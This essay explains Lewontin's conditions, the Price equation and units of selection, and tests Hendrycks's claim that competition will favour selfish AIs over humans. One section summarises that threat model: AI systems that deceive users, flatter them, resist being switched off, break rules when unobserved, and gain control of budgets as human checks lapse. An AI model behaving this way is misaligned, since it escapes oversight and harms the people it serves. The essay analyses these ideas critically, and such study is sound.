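# Do firms, states and AI systems evolve by natural selection? Lewontin's conditions and the units of selection

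## What are Lewontin's conditions, and why are they used to predict that AI will displace humans?

Evolution by natural selection is the process by which a population changes because some kinds of members leave more descendants than others, and those descendants resemble their parents. Charles Darwin described it in 1859 for plants and animals. In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions, now known as Lewontin's conditions. They mention neither genes nor living things, so scholars have also applied them to ideas, customs and firms. Dan Hendrycks applied them to artificial intelligence in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argued that AI systems meet all three conditions, and that competition among the firms and armed forces that use AI will therefore favour systems that take over human work and decisions.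 On his account, this competition leads to displacement, in which humans lose roles and decision-making power to AI systems even if no system malfunctions.

### The three conditions

In the 1970 version, a population evolves by natural selection when the following hold:

1. **Variation.** The individuals differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
2. **Differential fitness.** The different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates in a given environment.
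3. **Heredity.** Parents who contribute more than average to later generations tend to have offspring who do so too. In Lewontin's phrase, "fitness is heritable".

Fitness here means the expected number of descendants, and heritability means how far differences among parents predict differences among their offspring.

The philosopher Elliott Sober's example of a herd of zebras shows why all three conditions are needed. Suppose that half the mares run at 50 kilometres an hour and half at 60, so that the average is 55, and that foals run as fast as their mothers. Lions catch the slow mares more often, so a fast mare leaves three surviving foals for every one that a slow mare leaves. The next generation averages 57.5. If any one of the conditions is missing, the average stays at 55. If every mare runs at 55, the lions still kill some and spare others, but all the foals run at 55 too. If the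 lions leave, fast and slow mares raise equal numbers of foals. If a foal's speed depends only on the grazing in its first year, fast mares still leave more foals, but those foals are no faster than the rest. If inheritance is partial, so that foals differ from the average by only half as much as their mothers did, the gain falls by half, to 1.25 kilometres an hour.

Lewontin later revised the heredity condition so that the trait must be heritable but fitness need not be. The revision appears in his essay "Adaptation", reprinted in *The Dialectical Biologist* (1985), which he wrote with the ecologist Richard Levins. It requires offspring to resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2007) uses height to show the advantage of this wording. In his example, height runs in families, and tall individuals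 have more offspring than short ones in one generation. The environment then changes, and height makes no difference to reproduction in the next generation. Fitness was not heritable, since the children of tall parents had no more offspring than anyone else, yet the population grew taller. Most later writers follow the 1985 wording for this reason.

Both versions describe a change in a population, not in its members. No zebra in the example gets faster. Levins and Lewontin (1983), in *Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution*, call Darwin's theory "variational" because the proportions of the types shift while each individual stays the same. They contrast it with "transformational" theories, in which a system changes because its members change, as when a historian describes each culture passing through a series of stages. An industry that becomes more efficient because every company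 retrains its staff has undergone a transformational change. The change looks like natural selection only if it is variational, as when the industry becomes more efficient because companies with untrained staff close.

### Why the conditions name no material

Darwin's argument did not depend on a correct theory of inheritance, which he lacked. As Lewontin made explicit, his own conditions require a correlation between parent and offspring, whether it comes from genes, other parts of the cell or cultural teaching. The conditions can also be met without a struggle over scarce resources. If one strain of bacteria divides faster than another, selection occurs even when they have more broth than either could use up. If one divides every twenty minutes and the other every thirty, a population that starts with equal numbers of each is four-fifths fast dividers after two hours.

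The same review describes a still simpler case, from experiments by the biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues. They put RNA molecules in a test tube with the raw materials and the enzyme needed to copy them. Copying errors produced mutants, and in some environments the mutants multiplied faster than the original. In the presence of a chemical that hinders copying, one mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1. Without the chemical, both doubled every 1.0 minutes, so the mutant had no advantage. All three conditions held while the chemical was present, even though the tube contained no organisms.

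Lewontin suggested that the same three conditions also apply to populations in place of individuals, and then describe how one population can increase its share of a species. He thought they could apply to anything from the molecules that preceded life to whole ecosystems. Any entity that meets the conditions as a member of a population is a unit of selection. A firm could be one if firms differ, if the differences affect how they fare, and if something about a successful firm recurs in later firms.

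Lewontin's best example of selection above the level of the organism is the myxoma virus, which the Australian authorities introduced to control rabbits. At first it killed more than 99 per cent of the rabbits it infected, but over the following years it became milder. Selection among virus particles inside a rabbit cannot explain this, because a mild particle has no advantage there over a lethal one. But mosquitoes carry the virus from rabbit to rabbit, and they do not bite dead rabbits. Each infected rabbit holds a separate population of virus. When the rabbit dies, that population dies out without founding another, so the populations that spread were the ones that left their rabbit alive.

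Lewontin did not conclude that selection is equally strong wherever the conditions hold. He started from a theorem of the statistician Ronald Fisher, according to which the average fitness of a population rises at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness. The theorem has many exceptions, but Lewontin kept its qualitative lesson, that a population can evolve only as fast as the differences in fitness among its units allow. He drew two consequences for comparing units:

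- Selection works faster on units that hand on their information unchanged. A bacterium copies itself almost exactly, while sexual reproduction reshuffles the parents' genes, and a group of animals is less likely still to found a second group just like it.
- Selection works faster on units with short lives. Populations usually outlast many generations of their members, so selection among populations is nearly always weaker than selection among individuals.

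He added that biologists in 1970 had almost no direct evidence for selection on anything other than individual organisms, and he found it remarkable that they accepted the idea so widely.

### Replicators and interactors

When a unit of selection is complicated, it helps to separate what gets copied from what succeeds or fails. Richard Dawkins, in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), based his account of evolution on the replicator, which passes on its structure through copies. The philosopher David Hull added the interactor, which meets the environment as a whole and whose success determines which replicators get copied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* uses deer as an example of interactors. If a gene gives a deer longer legs, wolves still chase the whole deer, so the deer is the interactor. If the deer escapes and breeds, its fawns may carry copies of the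 gene, which is the replicator. The lineage, the chain of ancestors and descendants to which the deer belongs, is what evolves over many generations.

In 1982, the philosopher Robert Brandon proposed using "levels of selection" for disputes about interactors and reserving "units of selection" for replicators. Lewontin's older, broader use of "units of selection" covers any entity that meets the three conditions.

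With firms and AI, different things can easily fill the two roles. A company goes bankrupt as a whole, but a rival may copy only its pricing method or its way of running a warehouse. Customers abandon an AI product, but the engineers who build its successor may start from the old product's model weights. These are the learned numbers that, together with the program that runs them, determine how a model responds. Anyone who says that firms or AIs evolve has to specify which of these things they mean.

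Godfrey-Smith disputes the claim that evolution needs replicators. He argues that the word implies a fixed standard of faithful copying, whereas Lewontin's conditions require only that offspring be more like their parents than like individuals picked at random from the parents' generation. Human populations evolve even though a child is not a copy of either parent. This argument makes it easier to extend the theory to things that copy badly or arise by imitation.

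### Hendrycks's argument about AI

Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, states his case as two claims: evolution by natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development. With the supporting steps written out, the argument runs:

1. AI systems vary.
2. Later AI systems resemble earlier ones.
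3. Some AI systems spread more than others.
4. Natural selection tends to favour selfish traits.
5. Competing firms and militaries must adopt the AI systems that win, or lose to rivals that do.
6. So influence passes to AI systems that do not serve humans.

The first three premises are Lewontin's conditions, which Hendrycks calls variation, retention and differential fitness. He expects variation because he expects many AI systems rather than a single all-powerful one. AI abilities improve gradually, so several developers are likely to have capable systems at any time. Their customers also want different things, so an army, a bank and a private person will each adapt a general model to their own purposes.

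Retention is the easiest condition to meet. Developers can copy a system or modify an earlier version, and one AI can learn by imitating another. Even a model trained from scratch reuses designs, data and training environments that worked before. Hendrycks writes that "as long as there is some similarity, the condition is met". He adds that retention does not require reproduction, since people pass on ideas even though ideas have no offspring. For support he cites the Price equation, a general formula for change in a population's average trait that does not depend on genes.

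This is looser than what Lewontin wrote. In 1970 he described entities that have "variation, reproduction, and heritability", and in 1985 he required that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble others. Hendrycks gives a stricter statement in his appendix, following Godfrey-Smith. The trait must correlate with how much information an individual leaves behind and be part of the cause, and the variation must carry over without a systematic bias. The last condition deals with a puzzle that Brandon devised. Suppose that rich people have more children than poor people, and that their children are richer than poor people's children, but that children on the whole are somewhat poorer than their parents. This decline can exactly cancel the effect of selection. In Godfrey-Smith's numerical version, wealth has a heritability of 0.74 and all three of the simple conditions hold, but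 the population does not change.

Hendrycks cites the market as the source of differential fitness. An AI that is accurate, cheap and useful will find more users, and rivals will imitate it. But a system can also spread because it only appears useful, for instance by telling users what they want to hear, or because it is hard to switch off. A system integrated into a company's daily operations is more likely to be running in five years than one that is easy to deactivate. A system may also spread by gaining resources and influence that make its owner more dependent on it.

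Hendrycks illustrates the whole process with web browsers. Internet Explorer lost its users to Chrome, Microsoft released its last version in 2022, and the company's new browser runs on the same underlying technology as Chrome. The example includes both kinds of change that Levins and Lewontin describe. Users switching browsers changed the proportions of types in a population, while the weekly repairs to each browser, which Hendrycks also counts as evolution, changed the individuals themselves.

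### What "selfish" means

The fourth premise depends on Hendrycks's unusual definition of selfishness as "egoistic or nepotistic behavior which increases propagation, often at the expense of others". The definition refers to the propagation of information, and it does not require intention. A male lion that takes over a group of females often kills the previous male's cubs, which makes the mothers mate again sooner. The lion does not have to know this. The habit spread because males that had it left more offspring. Similarly, Hendrycks writes that an AI that automates a task and leaves a person without a job is often behaving selfishly, even if it has no concept of a person.

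Because the definition is based on information, it can classify a self-sacrificing act as selfish. For example, a worker bee that dies stinging an intruder protects the queen and the sisters who share its genes. An AI that harmed itself to help other AIs and did nothing for humans would also count as selfish in most of the paper. The definition also covers milder cases, such as a product that people adopt because it does a job better than the employee who used to do it.

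Hendrycks uses an argument about constraints to predict that AIs will deceive and pursue power. If one AI is told never to break the law and another is told not to get caught, the second can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when doing so would help and nobody would notice. It need not do this often to outperform the first. A company that looks only at results will see that the second system performs better and buy more of it.

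Altruism is also common in nature, but Hendrycks gives reasons not to expect it from AIs towards people. Vampire bats feed hungry neighbours, who may later return the favour. This only works while each side has something to offer, and he expects highly capable AIs to gain little from human help. Animals also make sacrifices for relatives. Under the biologist William Hamilton's rule, which Lewontin gives, a gene for altruism spreads if K > 1/r, where K is the recipient's gain divided by the altruist's loss, and r is the genetic correlation between them. Full siblings have an r of one half, so the gain must be more than double the loss. Between an AI and a human, r is close to zero, so no realistic gain would be large enough. (Hendrycks states the inequality the wrong way round, but his conclusion follows from the correct version.) He also argues that selection between groups would favour groups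 made up only of AIs over mixed groups, once humans no longer contribute anything that the AIs lack.

### Where firms and militaries come in

The traits of AI systems affect people's fate through competition among organisations. Hendrycks compares a company that refuses to hand work to AI with a clothing maker that insists on manual looms. In his scenario, managers at a company that adopts AI check the systems' output at first, but after months without a correction the checks seem like a waste of money and the company drops them. It then gives the systems more open-ended instructions, because a system that can plan a whole marketing campaign is worth more than one that needs detailed directions, and eventually the systems control budgets and staff.

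His military example uses invented numbers. Commanders believe that giving AI more autonomy carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it, and that refusing while the enemy goes ahead means certain defeat. Each side may accept the risk, although neither wants the result.

In Hendrycks's argument, firms are the environment that determines which AIs spread. They also form a population of their own, in which successful businesses are imitated and unsuccessful ones disappear. He argues at length that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, and a table in his appendix lists ten kinds of thing that meet them, including languages, car designs and political parties, but not firms or states.

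Much earlier writing about the dangers of AI imagined a single system that acquires a harmful goal because its training went wrong. Hendrycks's argument would still apply if that problem were solved. Even if some developers build AIs that reliably care about people, others can build less scrupulous AIs, and these will take customers from the developers who were more careful.

### The two steps that need testing

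The argument takes a large step from showing that the conditions hold to concluding that selection is a dominant force in AI development. Musical genres also meet the conditions as Hendrycks states them, so meeting them takes little. He acknowledges this when he writes that the conditions turn the risk into "a question of degree". He says that anyone who thinks selection on AI is negligible must either deny that it occurs or argue that its intensity is low. Arguing for low intensity means arguing that AI systems will adapt slowly, that there will not be many different ones, and that they will face little competition. All three claims can be investigated, as can the quantities Lewontin used to compare units of selection: how much fitness varies, how faithfully differences pass on, and how long a generation lasts. Hendrycks expects AI to have an enormous advantage in generation length, since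 its generations could eventually take minutes. One objection is that people breed AI systems much as they breed dogs, but he treats a developer's choices under competitive pressure as a form of natural selection.

Lewontin's conditions do not determine which trait will spread, so showing that selection is a dominant force does not establish that selfish AIs will win. Spiegelman's mutant RNA had an advantage only while the inhibiting chemical was in the tube, and the myxoma virus became less lethal to its host because of how mosquitoes feed. Which traits spread among AIs depends on what customers pay for, what regulators punish, how often deception is discovered, and whether selection acts mainly on single models or on the companies responsible for them. Predicting displacement also requires showing that the traits that spread are harmful, since the definition of selfishness covers useful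 products as well as dangerous ones. Hendrycks allows that altruistic AIs might turn out to be the fittest, that humans might keep control over which AIs are fit, and that coordination among countries could suppress the competition the process depends on. He considers all of this unlikely unless people work to bring it about.

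## When do the three conditions build adaptations, and when do they only sort?

When a population meets Lewontin's conditions, its average traits usually change from one generation to the next, but the conditions don't determine how far the change can go. Lions that catch slow zebras only sort the herd, because it already contained both fast and slow zebras. Over many generations, selection can also build an adaptation, such as an eye, that no distant ancestor had. Either process could matter for Hendrycks's prediction. If some AI systems already deceive their users, sorting alone could make such systems common. Selection would have to build new adaptations for competition to produce forms of deception that no developer designed.

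### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price, a chemist who had turned to evolutionary theory, published an equation that splits the change in a population's average trait into two parts. As Mann explains in *The Price Equation Since Price* (2025), one part is due to selection and the other to everything else:

ΔZ̄ = Cov(w, Z) + E(w ΔZ)

- Z is a parent's value for some trait, such as height. Z̄ is the average of Z among the parents, and ΔZ̄ is the difference between the offspring's average and the parents'.
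- w is a parent's relative fitness, which is its number of offspring divided by the average number.
- ΔZ is the difference between the average value of a parent's offspring and the parent's own value.
- Cov(w, Z), the selection term, is the covariance of fitness and the trait. It is positive when parents with high values of Z tend to have more offspring.
- E(w ΔZ), the transmission term, is the average of ΔZ over all parents, with prolific parents counting for more.

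Suppose half a population has a trait. Let Z be 1 for individuals with the trait and 0 for the others, so that Z̄ is the trait's share, 0.5. Individuals with the trait leave 1.2 offspring on average, the others leave 1.0, and every offspring is a perfect copy of its parent. The overall average is 1.1 offspring, so relative fitness, w, is 1.2/1.1, or about 1.09, with the trait and 1.0/1.1, or about 0.91, without it. The covariance of w and Z is the average of w × Z minus the product of their averages, which is about 0.545 − 0.5 = 0.045. The transmission term is zero because no offspring differs from its parent. The trait's share therefore rises from 50 per cent to about 54.5 per cent in one generation.

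If nothing else changes, the share reaches 86 per cent after ten generations and 97.5 per cent after twenty. Once nearly everyone has the trait, there is almost no variation left for selection to act on, and the population consists almost entirely of a type that it contained from the start.

*A Pricean Formalization of Gaia* (Bourrat 2023) rearranges the equation, under some simplifying assumptions, so that Lewontin's conditions appear as separate factors. The selection term becomes H² × β × Var(Z), where H² is heritability, β is the increase in relative fitness per unit of the trait Z, and Var(Z) is the trait's variance. If any factor is zero, selection produces no change. In the worked case the factors are 1, 0.18 and 0.25, and their product is again 0.045.

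The Price equation is an identity, so it holds for any population whose members we can track over time. Queller (2017), in *Fundamental Theorems of Evolution*, ranks it above Fisher's theorem because it requires fewer assumptions and Fisher's theorem follows from it. But because the equation always holds, it cannot show that a particular process is powerful. Luque and Baravalle (2021), in *The Mirror of Physics*, compare it with Newton's second law, which has almost no empirical content until someone adds a specific force such as gravity.

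One of Price's own examples, retold by Mann, shows that his equation applies even to simple sorting. A shopper picks the good apples from a grocer's stock. The apples in her basket are better on average than the apples in the shop, so the selection term is positive, but none of them is better than the grocer's best apple. As Hendrycks noted, the equation covers retention without reproduction. But it also covers the apples, so the fact that it applies to a process is no evidence that the process can build anything.

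### What happens when copying is imperfect

Copying errors can cancel an advantage in fitness. Suppose one in ten offspring of parents with the trait fail to inherit it. In the first generation the selection term still adds 4.5 percentage points to the trait's share, but the transmission term removes 5.5, so the share falls from 50 per cent to 49.1. It keeps falling until it settles at 40 per cent, where gains and losses balance. If the failure rate is one in six or higher, the trait eventually disappears, because each carrier then leaves, on average, no more than one offspring with the trait.

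How far selection can move a trait that varies by degree, such as speed or cost, depends on what imperfect copies fall back towards. Suppose that in each generation the breeding parents average S above the population as a whole, and that offspring keep a fraction b of their parents' deviation from a fixed baseline. If the population's average is x above the baseline, the breeding parents average x + S and their offspring average b(x + S). Change stops when b(x + S) equals x, which happens at x = bS/(1 − b). With b = 0.3, the population cannot move more than about 0.43S from the baseline, however long selection continues.

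Now suppose that offspring fall back towards the population's current average. The breeding parents exceed that average by S, and their offspring exceed it by bS. The next round starts from this higher average, so the average rises by bS every generation for as long as variation lasts.

| Fraction kept (b) | Fixed baseline: ceiling | Fixed baseline: after 100 generations | Current average: after 100 generations |
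|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43S | 0.43S | 30S |
| 0.9 | 9S | 9S | 90S |
| 0.99 | 99S | 63S | 99S |

Ordinary heredity in animals works in the second way. Part of a fast mare's speed may come from her genes and part from good grazing in her first year. Her foal gets the genetic part and, on average, ordinary grazing, so it is slower than she was. But the genetic part does not fade further in later generations. The breeder's equation, which Queller derives from the Price equation, covers this case: the response to selection equals the selection differential (S here) multiplied by heritability. Breeders can therefore keep improving a trait even when its heritability is low.

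A fixed baseline applies when something pulls every copy back toward the same point, whatever earlier generations achieved. For example, managers might copy a rival's method but keep only 30 per cent of what made it unusual, and otherwise follow the trade handbook. If the handbook never changes, they lose most of each improvement. If its editors revise it every year to match average practice in the industry, managers can still improve steadily, even though they copy no more accurately. Cultural-evolution theorists call such fixed points cultural attractors.

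Low fidelity therefore does not by itself rule out continued evolution. Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that corporations inherit too little from one another to evolve is much stronger if their imperfect copies return to a fixed baseline than if the baseline moves with the industry. A single comparison of parents and offspring cannot distinguish these cases, because in a population that starts at the baseline, both give the same b and the same first-generation change, bS. They diverge only in later generations.

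### When the conditions hold and nothing changes

In Brandon's puzzle about rich parents, whose children are on the whole poorer than they are, the two terms of the Price equation cancel. Godfrey-Smith's textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* gives a version with four individuals, two large (Z = 2) and two small (Z = 1). The large ones leave three offspring between them, two large and one small, and the small ones leave one, which is small. Large parents have more offspring, and offspring tend to resemble their parents, but the new generation again has two large and two small members. The selection term is +0.25 and the transmission term is −0.25.

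Godfrey-Smith's 2007 paper gives further cases in which standard statements of the conditions fail. In one, a population has three short and three tall members. Each short member has one short offspring, and two of the tall members have one tall offspring each. The remaining tall member has seven offspring, four of them tall and three short. Tall parents have more offspring, and height has a heritability of about 0.86 when every parent counts equally. But the twelve offspring are half short and half tall, like their parents. The parent with the most offspring passed on its height least reliably, and a heritability figure that ignores how many offspring each parent has doesn't account for this.

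Selection can also favour a middle value that does not breed true. Suppose tall individuals carry two copies of one gene variant, short individuals carry two copies of another, and medium ones carry one of each. If medium individuals leave the most offspring, both variants survive, because two medium parents produce tall and short offspring as well as medium ones. The proportions of each height can then settle and stay the same from one generation to the next, even though height is heritable and affects reproduction. Godfrey-Smith accepts that cases where selection exactly cancels a bias in inheritance are special, but the medium-height case does not depend on such a coincidence and resembles situations geneticists know well.

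Evolution can also occur when the wording of the conditions excludes it. In another of his cases, every individual splits into two, so all have the same number of offspring, but one type splits every day and the other every two days. The faster type multiplies by 2 each day and the slower type by about 1.41. This is clearly natural selection, but Lewontin's 1985 wording excludes it by requiring different numbers of offspring. Counting copies of AI systems without measuring how quickly they appear would miss this kind of selection too.

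A heritable trait can also spread without being selected for, either because individuals with the trait have more offspring by accident or because it happens to accompany another trait that is useful. In both cases the selection term of the Price equation is positive, as it would be if the trait were selected for. The philosopher Samir Okasha proposed separating selection from chance by comparing each individual's actual number of offspring with its expected number. Godfrey-Smith replies that an outcome can match expectation and still come about by accident. He requires instead that differences in the trait help to cause the differences in reproduction. No covariance formula contains that requirement, so checking it means investigating why the successful individuals succeeded.

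Godfrey-Smith concludes that no short statement can both cover every case of evolution by natural selection and predict when a population will change. Exact cancellation is unlikely outside a contrived example, but partial cancellation is common. Listing the ways firms or AI systems vary, inherit and multiply is therefore not enough to establish how much they will change, or even in which direction.

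### How selection builds

Selection builds adaptations when each round of variation starts from the results of the previous round. Dawkins illustrated this with a computer program that bred random strings of letters towards the phrase "METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL". Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, recasts the example as a combination lock with 23 letter wheels, one for each letter of the phrase, and calculates how long it would take to open. Spinning all the wheels at random once a second would take about 10²⁵ years on average. If each correct letter stays in place once it appears, the lock opens in about ten minutes.

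Large numbers of trials do not make up for a lack of accumulation. In Arthur's calculation, a billion random trials can be expected to find a sequence of about six letters, and a billion individuals making a billion trials each can be expected to find one of only about twelve. He contrasts this kind of search with a series of sieves, each finer than the one above. The finest sieve alone would let through the same beads as the whole series, even though beads that fall through every sieve look as though they have passed a long process of improvement. Weathering sorts granite in the same way, dissolving the feldspar and mica and leaving the quartz to form a beach.

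An old objection is that selection can only remove things, so it cannot create any. The botanist Hugo de Vries called natural selection "only a sieve" in 1906. In his chapter, Godfrey-Smith answers this objection with the evolution of the eye. Suppose that an eye requires many genes and that some individuals have all but one of them. While these individuals are rare, the last mutation is unlikely to occur in one of them. If the genes they already have are useful for some other reason, selection makes these individuals common, and the last mutation is then much more likely to occur in one of them and complete an eye. Selection in this example amplifies as well as filters, and the absolute number of carriers matters because each is a separate opportunity for the next mutation.

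Copying must still be accurate enough for each gain to survive until the next one arrives. Arthur calls the limit the error threshold. In the lock, it is the rate at which correct letters change back so often that the search becomes effectively random. There must also be a series of permitted steps to the target, or this kind of search cannot reach it. Arthur compares evolution with the puzzle in which a player turns HEAD into TAIL one letter at a time and every step must be a word: HEAD, HEAL, TEAL, TELL, TALL, TAIL. The lock takes about six times as many trials when the letters must be corrected in one particular order as when they can be corrected in any order.

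### Darwinian spaces

Since so much depends on degree, Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, replaced the yes-or-no test with a set of scales. Together the scales form a space in which each population has a position. O'Connor (2012), in *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, a review of the book, sets out the main ones:

- Fidelity of inheritance. If it is too low, changes between generations swamp selection, a situation that biologists call error catastrophe.
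- Smoothness of the fitness landscape. On a smooth landscape, a small change in a trait makes a small difference to fitness. On a rugged one, a small change can be disastrous or hugely beneficial.
- Dependence of success on intrinsic features. Long legs are an intrinsic feature of a deer. Standing where lightning strikes is not.

The list also includes the amount of variation and the strength of competition between members, and Godfrey-Smith regards it as incomplete. Populations that score high, which he calls paradigm cases, can evolve new and useful structures, while others are marginal.

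A separate set of scales measures reproduction, because estimating heritability or fitness requires knowing which individuals are the parents of which. These scales apply to things made of smaller reproducing parts, and they measure whether a new individual passes through a narrow bottleneck, whether only specialized parts reproduce, and how integrated the whole is. A deer scores high on all three. It starts as a single fertilized egg, so a mutation in that egg can reach every cell of its body. Only its eggs or sperm contribute to the next generation, and its organs cannot live apart. A herd of buffalo that splits into two scores low, since the new herd starts with many animals, most adults can breed, and the animals can live without the herd.

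The cells in a deer's body are another kind of marginal case. They vary, divide and pass on their genes, so they meet Lewontin's conditions. But only reproductive cells contribute to the next generation of deer, so a liver cell has no descendants in it, however well the cell functions. Whether a cell's lineage continues depends mostly on where the cell is in the body. Godfrey-Smith describes such cells as "de-Darwinized", meaning that the evolution of the larger unit has weakened selection among its parts. A population can therefore meet all three conditions and still have little scope to evolve independently if a larger system controls which of its members reproduce.

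O'Connor doubts that anyone can place real populations in these spaces. A landscape that is moderately smooth everywhere may have the same average smoothness as one that is half flat and half rugged, although evolution would proceed differently on each. Fidelity is similarly hard to score, since one trait may be inherited accurately while another is not. Godfrey-Smith replies that the spaces are a heuristic, and that a score of high or low may sometimes be the best available. The difficulty with fidelity is a reason to assess inheritance in firms and AI systems one trait at a time and to distrust any single figure for the whole.

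### Can persistence or growth replace reproduction?

Companies and states often last a long time without producing anything like offspring. Some philosophers argue that such things can evolve anyway. Frédéric Bouchard, for example, discusses Pando, a grove of quaking aspen whose trees all grow from a single root system. Pando covers about 40 hectares and spreads by sending up new stems within 30 or 40 metres of old ones. Stems in good soil last longer and new stems come up near them, so the grove adapts to its site by becoming denser where conditions suit it, without producing another grove.

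Bourrat extends the point with the Price equation. He replaces the number of offspring with relative growth, and treats an entity's later state as its descendant. On this view, selection can lead to complex structures without reproduction, provided that surviving entities grow to replace those that disappear. His main application is James Lovelock and Lynn Margulis's Gaia hypothesis, which holds that the Earth and its living things form a self-regulating system. The Sun has become at least 30 per cent brighter since life began, but the Earth has stayed habitable. Critics object that there is only one Earth and it has no offspring. Bourrat answers that selection could have acted among parts of the Earth, such as ecosystems, and so changed the whole.

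Bourrat's reasoning relies on the Price equation applying at more than one level. A change that belongs to the transmission term when planets are the units may be due to selection when ecosystems are the units. Similarly, a company that becomes more efficient has simply changed if companies are the units, but it may have changed because some of its working methods spread and others died out. This shows that his account of Gaia is coherent, but whether ecosystems ever competed in the way it requires is an empirical question.

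Survival alone explains less than survival with growth. If a hundred firms start out, no others join them and none changes, the fragile ones will fail first and the survivors will be sturdier on average. No survivor will be sturdier than the sturdiest firm at the start, so the process only sorts the firms that were already there. Godfrey-Smith's 2007 definition therefore excludes change that comes only from some individuals outliving others.

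Growth can shift shares by the same amount as reproduction. If two firms each employ half of an industry's workers, and one grows by 20 per cent while the other stays the same size, the growing firm's share rises to 54.5 per cent, as in the worked case. But growth may not add as many chances for further improvement. When reproduction adds 20 per cent more carriers of a trait, the next improvement could arise in 20 per cent more individuals. A larger firm adds separate chances only if its branches try different things and keep what works, as Pando's stems grow in different patches of soil.

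Arthur goes further and argues that cumulative selection can act without a population, on a single entity, if the entity's features vary randomly, if some states last longer than others, and if variation stays below the error threshold. He counts the training of a neural network as an example, since training adjusts the network's numbers step by step and the steps shrink as its errors do. The example fits the condition of random variation poorly, because each adjustment follows a calculated direction that reduces error on the current batch of data, and chance enters mainly through the choice of batch. Arthur acknowledges that perhaps too many processes can satisfy his conditions. Even if training counts as cumulative selection, it improves one model towards a goal that its developers set. This is not evidence that models compete with one another, or that the winners are those that spread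 to the detriment of humans.

### What to ask of each candidate

Four questions follow for firms, states, practices and AI systems.

1. How many units are there? In a small population, chance can easily outweigh an advantage. Suppose that a new variant begins as one individual with an expected 1.2 offspring, that everyone else can expect 1.0, and that actual numbers scatter randomly around these averages (following a Poisson distribution). Even in a large population, the variant's line dies out about 69 per cent of the time. A population of thousands may produce the variant again, but a population of five may never do so.
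2. How faithful is the copying, and what do imperfect copies fall back towards? The answer may differ from trait to trait, and it takes several generations of data to tell a fixed baseline from a moving one.
3. How many generations can pass before conditions change? With fitness of 1.2 against 1.0 and perfect copying, a trait needs about 25 generations to spread from 1 per cent of a population to half of it. That is about eight hours for bacteria that divide every twenty minutes, and five centuries for organizations whose generations last twenty years.
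4. How far do traits, rather than luck, decide which units succeed? A firm may prosper because of its methods, or because it found oil under its car park. A single success cannot settle this. Better evidence would be the same trait winning in many independent cases, or an experiment that changes the trait and leaves everything else alone.

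## What do firms pass on, and do they have offspring?

Firms differ, and some prosper while others close, so two of Lewontin's conditions are easy to find, but inheritance is harder to find. Most firms never start another firm, and a manager who wants to imitate a rival can rarely see everything that makes the rival work. Anyone who claims that firms evolve has to specify what firms pass on and how much of it arrives intact.

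### Routines in place of genes

In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter proposed that a firm's routines play the role of genes. According to AcaWiki's summary of the book, they offered their theory as a better description of firms than the orthodox theory, which is built around optimization.

A routine is a repeated pattern of organizational behaviour. For example, a bakery's staff may use the same method each evening to decide how many loaves to bake. The routine stores part of what the bakery can do, and it usually outlasts any one baker. If profits fall too low, the managers adjust the routine or try to copy a rival's, which Nelson and Winter call search. If profits are good, they leave the routine alone and open more shops that run the same way. The routine then accounts for a larger share of the town's bread, although no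 bakery has had offspring.

In the Price equation, a bakery that changes its own routine contributes to the transmission term, while a profitable bakery that expands contributes to the selection term. Either or both can raise an industry's productivity, so rising productivity is not evidence of selection unless someone has measured the two terms separately.

### The firm as the interactor

Hodgson and Knudsen (2004), in *The Firm as an Interactor*, argue that routines are replicators, comparable to genes, and that the firm is the interactor, comparable to an organism. They define a routine as a disposition of an organized group, not as the behaviour itself, so a company that works from Monday to Friday still has its routines on Sunday, when nobody is carrying them out. Habits are the corresponding dispositions of individual people, and a routine depends on many people's habits triggering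 one another, as when one clerk's finished form prompts the next clerk to check it.

Hodgson and Knudsen judge whether routines replicate by four requirements from Robert Aunger's work on cultural transmission. The original must help to cause the copy, the copy must resemble it in relevant respects, the information behind the resemblance must come from the original, and one thing must become two. They argue that routines can meet these requirements. Employees take working methods to new employers, consultants carry them between clients, and a company may try to copy another's practice.

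Hodgson and Knudsen accept that routines do not last as long as genes and are copied less accurately. A new employee can see a colleague's behaviour but not the habits behind it, and may develop different habits that produce similar behaviour. Because the employee copies behaviour, changes the colleague made last week are passed on along with everything older. If copying is too noisy, selection has nothing stable to act on. They leave it to empirical research to establish whether copying in the economy is accurate enough.

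A firm qualifies as an interactor under their test, which concerns what else disappears when the entity does. When a firm goes bankrupt, its routines very probably disappear, because they depend on particular people working together, but the employees' own habits and other firms survive. The firm's characteristics also affect how common its routines become, since profitable firms expand and rivals imitate them.

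A team inside a firm usually does not count as an interactor, because it dissolves when the firm does. After a merger, however, a team may survive inside the buyer. Hodgson and Knudsen reply that acquired teams seldom survive intact, though they do not entirely rule out that a team could be an interactor.

### Penrose on deliberate choice

The economist Edith Penrose objected to this kind of reasoning in a 1952 paper on biological analogies, thirty years before Nelson and Winter's book. She criticized, among others, Armen Alchian, who had compared economic competition to natural selection. As Levallois reconstructs her argument in *Why were biological analogies in economics "a bad thing"?*, an analogy can explain something only if the two series of events have enough in common. Penrose held that organisms and firms do not, because the people who run firms have purposes. In her own theory,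 firms grow because businessmen look for profits.

Penrose also thought it obscure to explain a firm's growth by a "genetic nature". A Darwinian theory of firms therefore needs a counterpart to heredity, and Nelson and Winter proposed routines as one. Their proposal doesn't answer her argument that an innovation makes more sense as someone's attempt to achieve something than as a chance mutation.

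Deliberate choice does not by itself prevent evolution by natural selection. Lewontin's conditions do not require variation to be random, and Hodgson and Knudsen point out that Darwin treated animal breeding as a special case of natural selection. But deliberate choice is also a rival explanation for an industry's good practices. If managers can foresee what will work, most firms may use a good method because their managers designed or chose it well, even if no firm ever failed for lack of it.

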